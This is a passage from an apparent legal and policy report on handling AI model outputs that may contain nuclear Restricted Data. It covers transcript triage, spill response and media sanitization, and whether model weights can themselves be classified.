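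The laboratory can reduce the amount of review by designing the test with fewer questions or shorter answers. It can also group the 20 answers to each question so that the classifier reads them together, with the relevant guide topic in front of him. He should still look at every answer, because the one that differs from the other 19 may contain fact A.

#### What an automated filter would catch

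Alternatively, software could choose which transcripts the classifier reads. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 transcripts contain RD, and a tool detects 95% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Contains RD | Contains no RD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 499 | 518 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,481 | 9,482 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The classifier now has 518 transcripts to read, which takes about 52 hours instead of 1,000. Only about one flag in 27 is correct, but the time saved makes that acceptable. The missed transcript is a more serious problem. If the laboratory treats everything unflagged as unclassified, it will move that transcript, which contains RD, to an ordinary network, where people may copy it for years before anyone notices.

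One miss is only the average. If the tool's errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that it misses at least one of the 20. To have a 90% chance of missing none, it would need to detect about 99.5% of true cases. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. If the model tends to express fact A in a form that the tool does not recognize, the tool may miss every transcript where fact A appears in that form.

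Spot checks are of limited help. A random sample of 500 unflagged transcripts would have only about a 5% chance of including the missed one. Even if there were 26 missed cases, a sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about one time in twenty. A clean sample can show that the tool has not failed badly, but the remaining transcripts may still contain RD.

The 95% figure is hard to obtain because measuring it requires transcripts that classifiers have already found to contain RD, and only people with access to RD may hold them. A company without clearances can build a filter for nuclear subjects, but it cannot measure how often the filter misses RD.

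The government has long used a simple version of triage. The Office of Declassification's *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, a public booklet from the Department of Energy, lists subjects and phrases that suggest a document needs review, such as references to an atomic or nuclear warhead. The list makes sense for files that are mostly about other subjects. In a test about nuclear weapons, almost every transcript would contain a listed phrase, so the classifier would still have to read nearly all 10,000. The list could still miss an equation or a table of numbers that contains fact A but none of the phrases. A company might find the list more useful for searching general chat logs to find conversations that need a closer look.

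### What government trials have found

The State Department has reported the most detailed results. Its diplomatic cables come up for declassification review after 25 years, and the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Public Meeting Highlights Artificial Intelligence (AI) Applications for Modernizing Declassification* (2024) reports that the volume had made human review unsustainable. The department trained a model on its reviewers' 2020 and 2021 decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then tried it on more than 78,000 cables from 1997. According to Government Executive (2023), the model sorted them into those it could confidently mark for release, those it could confidently mark for continued protection, and those that needed human review.

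The model agreed with human reviewers about 96% of the time. State Department officials writing in FedScoop put the figure at over 97% and said five data scientists spent three months on the project, using more than 300,000 classified cables for training and testing. Graviss (2023) also gave an accuracy above 97% in Senate testimony and said the process was over 60% faster in testing. By June 2024, according to the department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024), the software had reviewed 450,000 cables and cut the volume that people had to read by 80%. The department deliberately kept human review to check quality, handle uncertain cables and notice when the subjects of the cables changed over time.

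A similar cut would reduce the laboratory's reading from 1,000 hours to 200. The accuracy figures are harder to apply here because reviewers release the vast majority of these cables. If they released 95%, software that released everything would match their decisions 95% of the time while catching no secrets. For RD, the important figure is the share of truly classified items that the software wrongly clears, which an overall agreement rate does not show. If the 96% covers the whole 1997 group, the model's decisions differed from the reviewers' on about 3,100 cables, and the reviewers may have been wrong about some of them.

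The department's task was also easier than a laboratory's. Cables have a uniform structure, and the department had hundreds of thousands of past decisions to learn from, whereas a laboratory is unlikely to have a comparable stock of reviewed transcripts. The department's reviewers were deciding whether 25-year-old secrets still needed protection under an executive order, while a laboratory has to decide whether new model output matches a topic in a guide. According to the American Historical Association's account of the pilot, the algorithm does not understand the information it categorizes. That limits how far anyone should trust it to recognize a fact in an unfamiliar form.

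The Defense Department has sponsored related work at the University of Maryland. Federal News Network quoted J.D. Smith, who headed the records and declassification division at the Pentagon's Washington Headquarters Services, as saying that the project had validated a proof of concept for using AI to manage and declassify records.

Research on derivative classification is closer to the laboratory's problem because it deals with assigning classification levels to documents. In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, a technical report sponsored by the Air Force's AI program at MIT, Gelbard and Hamilton estimate that manual classification takes millions of hours of labour. They see significant potential in machine assistance but call for larger and more carefully prepared datasets. They also suggest building official classification guidelines into the models, perhaps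 by having the software retrieve the relevant passages. This would be nearly essential for RD, because a derivative decision must rest on a guide, a bulletin or a marked source, and a tool that has only learned what secret documents tend to look like cannot supply the source required on the "Derived From" line.

### Using triage within the rules

Part 1045 gives software no authority to decide that a transcript is unclassified. A classifier must review any matter that potentially contains RD. Under UCOR's notice to staff, even unclassified information needs review if a guide covers its subject. The laboratory can still use a tool to set the order of review. The classifier would read the 518 flagged transcripts in the first two weeks, leaving time to refer difficult ones to the Director.

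The laboratory would need permission to have classifiers read fewer than all 10,000 transcripts. Section 1045.20 lets an agency ask the Director for an exemption from a procedural requirement, or for an "equivalency", meaning a different procedure that meets the same intent. The laboratory's sponsoring agency could propose that classifiers read every flagged transcript and a sample of the rest, and that the laboratory keep all the unflagged ones on the classified system. The last condition matters most because any RD the tool misses would stay where the laboratory is allowed to keep it, so the mistake would not cause a spill.

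The request should include the tool's measured detection rate, the kinds of transcript used to measure it, and what the laboratory will do if the sample contains a case the tool missed. Only an agency can apply, so a company that wants this arrangement has to persuade its government partner to apply. The company should do this before the test begins, because the 180 days start when the model writes the first transcript.

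## Responding when suspected Restricted Data reaches an unclassified system

Official documents use the term "spillage" when classified information appears on a system that is not authorized to hold it. Spillage occurs if the laboratory's filter misses a transcript that contains RD and someone then moves the transcript to an ordinary network. When a company tests a model on its own servers, spillage occurs as soon as the model writes RD, because those servers are not authorized to hold it.

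Officials usually think of a spill as protected information moving from a higher protection level to a lower one, which is how a training aid from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) describes it. For example, someone might copy a paragraph from a Secret report into an ordinary email. Unlike that paragraph, the tester's two pages have no owner, marking or source document, so she has to begin the response without knowing whether there has been a spill.

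### Which spill rules bind a private developer

The government's basic procedure comes from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body. Its *National Policy on Classified Information Spillage* (2006) requires agencies and their contractors to report and isolate a spill immediately and to have the owner of the information verify it. The CNSS *National Instruction on Classified Information Spillage* (2008) gives more detailed steps and covers private and commercial systems as well as government ones. If the owner of a private system has no contract with the government, agency heads must ensure that an inquiry takes place, and the other steps apply only "to the extent practical". The instruction therefore gives such an owner a good idea of what officials will try to do, but the duty to act falls on the officials.

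Neither document mentions Restricted Data (RD). Both take their definition of classified information from an executive order on national security information (NSI) that a later order has replaced, whereas RD gets its status from the Atomic Energy Act. The instruction does cover information on a system that isn't approved for that information's "category", which would fit RD on a system approved only for NSI. A developer can follow the steps without settling whether the documents cover RD.

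The Department of Energy sets its own rules on security incidents in DOE O 470.7, which replaced several older security orders, including those on information security and incidents, on 5 August 2026. The order binds the department and any contractor whose contract includes it. A contractor whose contract still lists an older order must follow that order until the contract changes. That can happen quickly, as it did at Fermilab, a physics laboratory in Illinois. Its contract list shows the new order with the date 18 August and marks four of the orders it replaced as removed that day. A company working under a laboratory agreement should read the agreement to find out which incident rules it has accepted.

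The department's order refers to section 117.8 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations for cases where a contractor has lost or may have compromised classified information. Part 117 is the government's operating manual for industrial security. According to the CNSS policy, an earlier edition applied only to contractors with classified contracts.

| Document | Who must follow it | Use to a company with no government agreement |
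|---|---|---|
| DOE O 470.7 | The department, and contractors whose contracts include it | A guide to how serious an incident is |
| 32 CFR part 117 | Companies with classified contracts | Shows what the company would take on by signing one |
| CNSS policy and CNSS instruction | Agencies and their contractors | Good practice, and a preview of officials' questions |
| NIST SP 800-53, including control IR-9 on spillage response | Federal agencies, for their information systems | Good practice |
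| NIST SP 800-88, on erasing storage media | Federal agencies, except for national security systems | Good practice |

So a wholly private company may have no binding spill procedure. It still has reason to follow one, because the Act's penalties for communicating RD can apply to anyone, and part 1045 may require the company to protect the text.

### The first hours

Suppose the tester opens the transcript a week after the model wrote the two pages. By then there are 13 copies. The transcript is in the company's log store, in replicas of that store at two other data centers, and in seven nightly backups. The outside firm that runs the grader model has a copy in its log, and two engineers have downloaded the file to their laptops.

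The company should first stop the run and every automated job that reads its output, including grading and the collection of training data. It should also suspend the rotation of its backups. If it keeps only seven nightly backups, the next one will add a new copy of the data and delete the oldest backup, which is the company's earliest record of what the log contained. Under the CNSS instruction, responders should keep operations going where they can, so the company need not shut down the servers that customers use.

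Next, someone should restrict access to the file where it is. Moving it to a "secure folder" usually means copying it, and the old copy may survive in the replicas and backups. The tester shouldn't paste the text into a support ticket, send her manager a screenshot or ask another AI model whether it looks dangerous. Any of these would make a fourteenth copy, on a system with its own backups. The CNSS policy treats all affected media as classified at the level of the spilled information until the response is complete. By that standard, the company should lock up both laptops, not just the downloaded files.

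Searching for copies can spread the text. An engineer who searches the company's systems for a sentence from page 2 will write that sentence into the search log. It is safer to search for the run number, the file name or the hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from the file's contents. A hash finds only exact copies, so the run number is more useful for finding excerpts and reformatted versions.

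The company should also start an incident log on a system that the spill has not touched. The log should identify the file by its number, and should not quote the text or say which sentence caused the alarm. The CNSS instruction lists 15 questions for a formal inquiry, and the company can answer many of them on the first day:

- when the spill occurred and what caused it;
- which servers the information passed through;
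- where it is now, and who had access to it;
- what the company has done to contain it.

Another question on the list is whether further inquiry would increase the damage. Suppose a company emails all of the roughly 60 employees who can open the log store to ask whether they have read page 2 of a certain transcript. Some who have not will go and look. The company can instead use access logs to find out who opened the file and speak only to those people. The CNSS policy requires responders to protect information about the incident as well, so only a few people should be able to read the incident log.

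### Reporting without spreading the text

Under the CNSS instruction, responders notify the information owner, two security managers and an incident response center. A cleared contractor will already have most of these contacts, but a wholly private company has no obvious information owner to call. Its best contact is probably the Department of Energy's Office of Classification, which, under Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, takes questions from anyone. A company that works with NNSA or a national laboratory should call the security contact there.

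The first message needs no technical content. The company could write:

"An AI model has produced about two pages of text that may contain Restricted Data. The text is on an unclassified commercial system, and we have limited who can access it. How should we deliver a copy, and what should we do with the other copies?"

The sender should not attach the transcript or include its title, and should use an account that the incident has not affected. The sender can also give the same message by phone, but should refuse to describe the text if asked.

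The company should not mail a copy either. The Department of Energy's *Administrative Change to DOE O 471.6 Admin Chg 2, Information Security* (2015) prohibited sending Secret matter by first-class mail. It allowed express services under conditions, including that a recipient of RD have a delivery address in the department's database. That order is no longer current, but a company would be wise to let officials arrange the collection.

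A contractor cannot wait for a classification decision before reporting an incident. The department's current order divides incidents into infractions and violations. An infraction is a failure to follow procedure that did not lead to loss or compromise, such as an engineer leaving the working-paper markings off a transcript that never leaves the vault. A violation is an event in which loss or compromise occurred "or is suspected". A transcript in a log store that 60 uncleared people can open would count as a violation if anyone suspects it contains RD.

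The classification decision follows the procedures for transcripts described earlier, and all 13 copies should stay locked until the decision arrives. If the decision is that the text is unclassified, there was no spill, but the text still needs the usual check for Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information.

### Whether to delete the text or preserve it

Under the CNSS policy, responders isolate a spill in a way that preserves evidence for a damage assessment, a criminal investigation or counterintelligence work. A tester whose first instinct is to delete everything would destroy that evidence. Once every copy is gone, officials cannot decide whether the text was RD, and the company cannot show that it wasn't. If the model wrote something new, the government also loses the text it would need to classify. Deletion may also look like concealment, even if the people who did it only meant to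 be careful.

But keeping the text means that an uncleared company may be holding RD on systems unfit to store it, where an intruder could take it at any time. Keeping 13 copies also provides little more evidence than keeping one.

The company can reduce the conflict by preserving one copy as evidence and locking the other 12 until officials give instructions. It should preserve a copy that it can physically hand over, such as the one on an employee's laptop, because exporting one from the log store would create a fourteenth. The laptop's owner disconnects it and switches it off, and the company locks it in a safe and records everyone who handles it. The remedies in the CNSS instruction include transferring affected media to a suitable environment and forfeiting them. Either would put the evidence in a place that may lawfully hold it, but the company would lose the laptop.

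If weeks pass without an answer, the company's lawyers may have to decide whether to erase the other 12 copies. Before erasing anything, the company should save the access logs, times, file sizes and hashes for each copy, because much of the inquiry concerns where the copies went rather than what they contained. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the draft of NIST's current guide, strongly advises federal system owners to consult their records officials before erasing anything. A company should likewise check whether a lawsuit or investigation requires it to keep its logs.

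### When a request to delete confirms a secret

If the company sends the department 40 transcripts and an official replies, "Please delete number 17," the official has told uncleared people which transcript contains something sensitive. Deleting the file does not undo that confirmation, because anyone who read number 17 still remembers it. The "no comment" policy exists to prevent this kind of disclosure.

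The timing of the department's reply can also reveal which transcripts contain Restricted Data. If the department clears 39 transcripts within a week but doesn't reply about the last one for three months, the company can guess that the last one contains it.

The request also changes the company's legal position, because the Act's penalties depend partly on what people had reason to believe. Staff might honestly have doubted that a model's confident prose was RD, but an official's request to delete it gives them much more reason to believe that it is.

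The department could ask the company to delete all 40 transcripts. That would hide which one is sensitive, but it would still suggest that at least one of them is, unless the department makes the same request every time. The two sides could agree in advance that the company will surrender or erase every transcript it submits, whatever the reviewers find, and will receive no individual results. The company would lose some harmless data and would not learn whether its staff are good at spotting RD.

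Such an agreement does not cover every case. If an engineer has sent the text to 20 people outside the company, officials may need to tell them the matter is serious in order to get it back. This would confirm to those 20 people that the text is sensitive, in order to stop it from reaching many more. A formal decision by the Secretary to classify the text would also confirm that it is sensitive, because a public notice must follow.

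### Why a disclosure does not declassify

Under section 1045.60 of the Code of Federal Regulations, an unauthorized disclosure of RD "does not automatically result in its declassification", so the company cannot assume that fact A is no longer secret just because 60 employees could have read it.

If disclosure declassified information, anyone could declassify a secret by leaking it. Most disclosures also reach a limited number of readers, who cannot be sure that what they read is true. An official announcement of declassification would confirm the information to everyone, which the "no comment" rule is meant to prevent.

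If an engineer has posted the transcript on a public website, the company should still protect the other copies. It should remove the post without announcing the reason and report the new location to the department.

A model's answer alone would rarely be authoritative or credible enough for the department to consider declassifying fact A. No expert has vouched for it, and the same model may have given several other answers to the same question. The answer would become more credible if people learned that the government was trying to recover it.

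A company that believes fact A is already common knowledge can propose that the department declassify it, because the regulation accepts such proposals from the public. If fact A was already RD, wide publication would give the department a reason to reconsider its classification but would not by itself declassify it.

### Sanitizing the thirteen copies

Deleting a file normally removes the computer's record of where the file is and leaves the data on the disk. Sanitization removes the data, or makes it unreadable, to a stated standard. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft describes three methods:

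- **Clear** replaces the data using the device's ordinary commands. It protects against simple attempts at recovery.
- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even for a state-of-the-art laboratory, but may leave the device usable.
- **Destroy** gives the same protection as purging and leaves the device unable to store data.

Clearing a drive is not enough, because foreign governments would be interested in RD and have laboratories that could recover it. Clearing is especially unreliable on the flash drives in most laptops, which keep spare capacity that the user cannot reach. In an example from the Chandramouli and Hibbard draft, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage but only 900 are available to the user. Overwriting all 900 could leave old data in the other 124, about 12% of the drive. Overwriting repeatedly doesn't help much. People used to overwrite hard drives as many as 39 times,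 a practice the draft advises against.

Physical destruction can fail too, since a hole through a drive leaves readable data around it. The draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* recommends shredding and pulverizing only for the least sensitive data, because modern drives store so much in a small area. Incineration and melting are among the alternatives. The final guide came out in September 2025 and leaves most technical details to other standards. According to NIST's announcement, organizations should follow the industry standard IEEE 2883, National Security Agency specifications, or another standard they have approved.

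For the 13 copies, the work would go roughly as follows.

| Copies | On the first day | After officials agree to disposal |
|---|---|---|
| Log store (1) | Restrict access to the file where it is | Move all other records to a new store with a new encryption key, then destroy the old key |
| Replicas (2) | Check that the restriction also works in both data centers | Destroy their keys, if they have separate ones |
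| Nightly backups (7) | Suspend rotation and block anyone from restoring them | Make a clean backup, then destroy the keys to all seven |
| Grader firm's log (1) | Ask the firm to restrict and keep the record, identifying it by request number | Ask for erasure and written confirmation, covering replicas and backups |
| Laptops (2) | Disconnect them, switch them off and lock them up | Surrender one as evidence; surrender the other or destroy its drive |

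The backups are easy to forget because nobody reads them. If the company erases only the other copies, an engineer who restores last Wednesday's backup a month later will put the transcript back in the log store.

The grader firm's copy is the hardest to control. The company cannot inspect the firm's systems, and the firm's log probably has replicas and backups, so 13 copies is a minimum. The company should ask the firm not to open the record, without explaining what is in it. It should also find out whether the firm's staff review requests by hand, whether any of those staff are outside the United States, and whether the firm trains models on its customers' data, because the department will want to know.

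The laptops may have made copies too, if they synchronize files with a cloud service or back themselves up to a drive at home.

#### Cloud storage

The company cannot melt the disks that hold its log store because they belong to a cloud provider and probably hold other customers' data. The provider may also move the company's files between disks without telling anyone. Chandramouli and Hibbard write that "cryptographic erase" may be the only viable option for such storage. The system stores the data in encrypted form, and the owner sanitizes it by destroying the key, which leaves the data on the disks but unreadable.

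Destroying the encryption key works only if the system encrypted the transcript before storing it and no other copy of the key survives. A copy in a backup or an administrator's password manager could still be used to recover the transcript. If the provider manages the key, the company has to trust the provider's claim that the key is gone. NIST's announcement describes new guidance on when externally managed keys may be acceptable.

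A single key often encrypts an entire log store. If one record in a store of two million is suspect, the company must move the other 1,999,999 before it destroys the key, and must check that the suspect record was not moved with them.

Officials may not accept cryptographic erase for RD. NIST's guide does not apply to national security systems without special approval, and a private company follows it voluntarily. Under the CNSS instruction, the choice of remedy depends on factors such as cost, the owner's requirements, and the gap between the information's classification and the level the system is authorized to hold. That gap is wide here, since the text may be Secret RD and the system is not authorized to hold any classified information. The encryption would also have to remain secure for as long as the information is sensitive. However, the CNSS policy calls for decisions that "realistically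 consider the potential harm", and officials are unlikely to shut down a commercial data center over a page that is probably wrong.

If a transcript reaches a lower-level network that an agency controls, the CNSS instruction lets a national laboratory isolate the affected systems and postpone sanitizing them until they leave the agency's control, unless the information owner decides otherwise. In the meantime, staff may overwrite the affected parts of a disk to keep using it. The company cannot rely on this provision because no agency controls its log store.

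For each item it sanitizes, the company should record the method, the date, who did the work, and who checked it. The NIST draft includes a sample certificate for this purpose. The certificate should identify the storage device and leave out any description of the text.

### If the text has entered a training set

If an automated process has already copied the transcript into a dataset for training models, the team must find every version of the dataset, including temporary files and copies that other teams have downloaded. Training software also converts text into numbers called tokens and saves them in files. These files look meaningless, but anyone with the model's vocabulary can turn them back into text, so the team should treat them as additional copies.

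If no training has taken place, the team can rebuild the dataset without the transcript and sanitize the old versions. It should not just delete the relevant rows and leave the dataset's change history in place, because the history would preserve those rows and show that they were the only ones removed.

If training has begun, the company should stop it and work out when the model first saw the transcript. Suppose the run has saved 50 checkpoints, and records of the training order place the transcript between the twelfth and the thirteenth. The first 12 checkpoints are unaffected, and the company can restart from the twelfth with a clean dataset. It should lock the other 38 and keep them out of any product. Nobody should test them by asking for fact A, because a correct answer would create a new transcript containing it. Erasing the dataset does not remove what a model has learned from it,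 and removing that is harder.

The team should also look for text that other software generated from the transcript, such as the grader model's explanations or practice questions that another model wrote. Searching by file name or hash will not find this text, but searching by run number may.

### Assessing the damage

If an inquiry finds loss, possible compromise or unauthorized disclosure, the CNSS instruction requires someone to determine the damage to national security. DISA's training aid assigns this to the authority that originally classified the information, along with subject-matter experts. The company cannot do it, because the damage depends on whether fact A is true and how much it would help someone.

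The company can supply the facts about exposure, especially who opened the transcript. If the access logs show that four of the 60 employees with access opened it during the week, officials will want to know who they are, whether any are foreign nationals, and whether they printed or forwarded anything. If the logs are incomplete, the assessors may have to assume that all 60 read it.

Agency heads decide whether to refer a case to the Justice Department, and officials bring in a counterintelligence organization if there are signs that a foreign intelligence service or terrorist group may be involved. Some cases are also reported to Congress. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program Management Operations* (2024), an order that the department replaced in August 2026, made the Deputy Secretary responsible for ensuring that the Armed Services Committees learned of each "significant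 nuclear defense intelligence loss". That duty comes from a statute, so replacing the order did not end it. Under the new order, officials are still expected to notify Congress of selected incidents.

When someone emails a paragraph from a Secret report, responders can recover the email and return the report to its safe. But sanitizing the 13 copies does not stop the model that wrote fact A from writing it again, perhaps for a customer. The assessment should therefore cover who else can use the model and whether it gives the same answer with its normal safeguards on. That test should be run on a classified system, because running it on the company's servers could cause another spill.

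The final report under the CNSS instruction must recommend corrective action to prevent a recurrence. After an ordinary spill, that might be better training for the person who emailed the data. After a spill from an AI evaluation, the company would have to change the test, the model or the system they run on.

### Arrangements to make before testing

Under the CNSS instruction, the choice of remedy depends partly on any existing agreement between the information owner's organization and the one that caused the spill. A developer should therefore seek an agreement with the department before testing. It should ask for a named contact and a deputy, a secure way to deliver suspect text, and an agreed method of sanitizing cloud storage. The agreement can also settle whether the developer will surrender every transcript it submits. An answer may take 60 days or more, so the developer should write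 well in advance.

One or two cleared employees would help, because they could receive classified instructions and handle the text, though the "no comment" rule would limit what they could tell their colleagues. A wholly private company cannot clear its own employees, because clearances come through the government. Under the department's current order, a contractor needs a facility clearance and a security officer if the contract is likely to require it to receive, generate or store classified information. A developer negotiating a testing agreement with a laboratory can ask whether its own work meets that description. A developer without cleared staff should agree with the department on who will collect an affected laptop and how soon.

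The most useful preparation is probably technical. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise organizations to understand how they could purge cloud storage before they put sensitive data in it. Suppose the company kept nuclear evaluation logs in their own store, encrypted with a key used for nothing else. Suppose it also left that store out of the nightly backups, blocked downloads to laptops, and ran the grader model on its own servers without a separate log. The same incident would then leave three copies, in the store and its two replicas, and destroying the key would make them all unreadable. The company would have no backups of these tests, but it could run a lost test again.

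A contract with an outside grader should specify how long the grader keeps requests, who can read them, and how quickly it will restrict access to a request when the company asks. Someone at the company must have the authority to stop a run at any hour without first proving that the text is classified.

The company can rehearse its response with a harmless transcript. A member of the security team inserts an invented phrase about gardening, waits a week, and asks the engineers to find every copy using only the run number. If they find nine of the 13 copies the security team knows about, the company learns which locations the engineers would miss in a real spill.

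The department's order requires each site to set out its criteria for security incidents in an approved security plan, and violating that plan can lead to civil penalties. A national laboratory that tests AI models should make sure its plan covers cases where a model generates text classified above the level allowed on the system. Otherwise the engineer on duty will have to decide during a run whether text that nobody copied or sent counts as an incident.

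## Whether model weights can be Restricted Data

Even if the tester's company secures every copy of her transcript, it still has the model that wrote it. The model's weights are a large file of numbers, and the company may keep copies on thousands of servers. If the weights themselves are classified, each of those copies is a spill, every engineer who can open one needs a clearance, and the company can no longer run the model on ordinary commercial servers. Part 1045 does not mention AI models, and no American court has ruled on whether model weights can be Restricted Data.

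### The question in the regulation's terms

Weights are "matter" because the regulation's definition covers electronic data in any form, but they are classified matter only if they contain or reveal classified information.

The eCFR text distinguishes information from "the medium in which it is contained", so strictly only information can be born secret. A weights file is a medium, and whether it is classified depends on the information it contains. An RD Derivative Classifier would normally decide that by comparing the file with a classification guide.

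A classifier cannot make that comparison by reading weights. If fact A is in the file, it is spread across many numbers that also contribute to other answers. That alone does not make the file unclassified. A compressed copy of a Secret report also looks like noise, but it contains the report because ordinary software can restore it. If the copy is encrypted and nobody has the key, the report can't be recovered, which is why destroying a key can count as sanitization. These examples suggest asking whether someone with the file and tools they could plausibly obtain can get the information out. For weights, that means running the model with freely available software and asking it a question.

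Unlike a compressed file, a model may give a different answer each time it is asked the same question. If a model gives 20 different values for one number, as in the earlier example, its weights reveal little more than a random number generator would. If 15 of the 20 answers give the right value, a reader with no other source could pick it out. Part 1045 sets no threshold between these two results.

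A user's prompt can also supply part of the answer. If a cleared scientist types most of a classified explanation and the model completes the last sentence, most of the Restricted Data came from the scientist.

### How the model came to know fact A

A model could produce a given fact because it was trained on Restricted Data, memorised public text, or worked the answer out from ordinary physics. The legal arguments differ between these cases, even if the output is identical.

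The case for classifying weights is strongest when a laboratory has trained a model on classified reports. The information was RD before training began, so nobody needs to decide again whether it is classified. The regulation's definition of a source document covers classified information that someone has "incorporated, paraphrased, restated, or generated in new form" in new matter. Weights that can reproduce a report's contents fit that description fairly well.

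A model trained only once on a report containing fact A, among millions of other documents, may have learned something about how reports are written and nothing about fact A. But its weights would still potentially contain RD, so the laboratory should protect them as classified until someone with the authority to do so decides otherwise.

Public text can contain RD, so a model that recites a web page may be reciting RD. Its weights would then hold a copy of the page in much the same sense as a web archive does. But if that makes the weights classified matter, then the archive, the search engine's index and every browser that has saved the page are classified matter too. The government rarely tries to recover such copies, partly because doing so would confirm that the page contains classified information.

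Sometimes a secret is revealed only when someone combines fact A with fact B. Classification by association requires the facts to be combined in a specific way. A library does not combine them by owning one book that contains A and another that contains B, and a model does not combine them merely by storing both. This argument is weaker if the model regularly explains, in response to ordinary questions, that A is the reason for B.

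Classification by compilation could apply to a model fine-tuned on a few hundred public papers chosen by a weapons scientist. Each paper may be unclassified, but the model's answers could reflect the scientist's selection. A general model trained on most of the public web does not reflect this kind of expert selection.

**Deriving the answer.** A model's weights might encode only textbook physics, and the model might derive fact A through a chain of calculations, perhaps using software tools. The weights would then contain no record of fact A. The output may still be RD, but the case for classifying the weights is weakest here.

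A company with good records of its training data can usually rule out having trained a model on RD. It is harder to tell whether the model memorized a particular fact or derived it. The obvious method is to search the training data for the fact, but that would record the fact in the search log.

### Zhang and Henderson's argument

Zhang and Henderson argue that weights might be "born secret" if they encode nuclear information that the public can retrieve. The secrecy would begin when training encoded the information. It might apply to the whole model or only to the weights responsible for the nuclear information.

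They distinguish between closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. The developer of a closed model can put a filter between the model and its customers. They suggest that if the filter stops the model from communicating nuclear secrets, the outputs might be secret but not the model itself. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, because people who download the weights can run them without a filter, and the developer cannot take the weights back after release.

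The argument's main strength is that it depends on retrieval, which someone can observe without interpreting the numbers in the file. It also gives a natural meaning to "reveals", the second verb in the definition of classified matter.

It would be hard to treat only some of a model's weights as classified. Researchers cannot reliably isolate the weights that hold one fact, and removing them could damage unrelated abilities. The ordinary rules for documents would not help, because one classified paragraph makes the whole document classified.

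The distinction between open and closed models doesn't fit the definition of classified matter. A Secret report is classified wherever it is kept. Similarly, if a model's weights contain fact A after publication, they also contained it before. A closed model may have a content filter, but the filter is usually separate software, so the weights can be identical to those the company would publish, and a thief could copy them without the filter.

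The distinction makes much more sense under the Atomic Energy Act's criminal provisions, which punish communicating RD. A company that publishes weights from which anyone can obtain fact A has arguably communicated fact A to the world, while a company that keeps the same weights behind an effective filter has not. In United States v. Progressive, the judge read "communicate" to include printing RD in a magazine, and the government could argue that uploading a file is similar. So Zhang and Henderson's argument is more convincing about what a developer may do with weights than about whether the weights themselves are RD.

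California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers liable for certain mass-casualty harms, including those from nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson point out that the Atomic Energy Act has no clause preserving state law on the subject, so federal law may already displace state rules on nuclear information from models. The risk of displacement exists whether the secret is in the weights or only in the outputs.

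Zhang and Henderson want the federal government to set clear thresholds and tell developers how to test for models that might be born secret. The tests would cover open models with embedded nuclear information and AI systems that could reconstruct secrets by using tools to do research. Large companies may be able to settle this in private conversations with officials, but smaller developers need a published process. Zhang and Henderson also doubt whether restricting information is the right approach. They suggest that if an ordinary person can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments may do better to concentrate on the steps that come after someone has the information.

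### Counterarguments

#### Basic science is presumed unclassified

Under the eCFR text, the government presumes that basic science is unclassified. On that presumption, it would have no reason to classify the weights of a model that has learned only basic science.

The presumption about basic science helps a company that wants to keep or publish a model with a good knowledge of physics. It does little for the two pages on the tester's screen, because Part 1045 also presumes that detailed weapon designs are RD, with no exception for designs that someone worked out from textbooks.

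#### A capacity is not a record

In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. The classification applied only to the paper, even though Phillips could presumably have written another. Nobody suggested that the physics lectures he had attended had become secret because a student could use them to design a weapon.

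A model that derives fact A resembles Phillips before he wrote his paper. The ability to derive a fact is not obviously "information" as the regulation defines it. If it were, every capable physics model would contain every secret someone could deduce from physics, including those nobody has discovered yet.

The comparison with a student has limits, because nobody can copy a student onto a thousand computers and a student is not "matter". The word "reveals" may also cover more than "contains". A spreadsheet might have a formula that calculates a secret number as soon as someone opens the file. It would be odd to call that file unclassified just because nobody had opened it yet. But a blank spreadsheet program can calculate the same number if an expert types in the right formula, and nobody would classify the program.

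A model that answers one ordinary question with fact A is like the prepared spreadsheet, while a model that reaches fact A only after an expert has guided every step for several days is like the blank program, because the expert supplied most of what mattered. Many models will fall between the two, and they will probably become more like the prepared spreadsheet as they improve. So the argument from capacity is strong for today's physics knowledge in general, but it could weaken for a particular model even if nobody added a secret to its training data.

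#### Private information needs a written determination

A private company can argue that its weights are unclassified until the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy makes a written determination under section 1045.90. As with transcripts, this argument is weaker if fact A is already a government secret, because the question is then whether the weights contain it. The argument doesn't help with weights that a laboratory trained on its own classified reports.

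A determination about weights would also be difficult to announce. The required public notice must protect both national security and "the interests of the private party". A notice can do both for an enrichment process known only to the firm that developed it. But if the notice named an open-weight model, everyone with a copy would learn that the model could produce nuclear secrets. Even a vague notice might let readers identify the model, since only a few companies make the most capable ones.

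A company without access to RD would have few ways to contest the result within the department. The regulation provides for formal challenges from people who have access. Members of the public may propose declassification, but the proposal must describe the information, and the company may not know what the government considers secret.

### European rulings on whether models contain their training data

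Courts and regulators in Europe have had to decide whether a model contains its training data, though under copyright and privacy law. Two courts reached apparently opposite conclusions within a week of each other in November 2025.

In GEMA v OpenAI, the Regional Court in Munich held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs. It also held that the lyrics' presence in the weights was itself a reproduction under copyright law, even though the weights represent them only as probabilities. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had shown that the models could reproduce the lyrics in response to simple requests, and the lyrics were too long and distinctive for the match to be chance. The court rejected OpenAI's argument that its models do not store particular training texts but reflect what they learned from the whole dataset. OpenAI could appeal, so the ruling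 was not final.

The High Court in London reached a different result in Getty Images v Stability AI. Getty, a photograph agency, claimed that Stability's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was an "infringing copy" of Getty's pictures and that Stability had imported it into the United Kingdom. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an "article" under UK copyright law, but she held that a model that has never stored or reproduced the pictures is not an infringing copy of them. She later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

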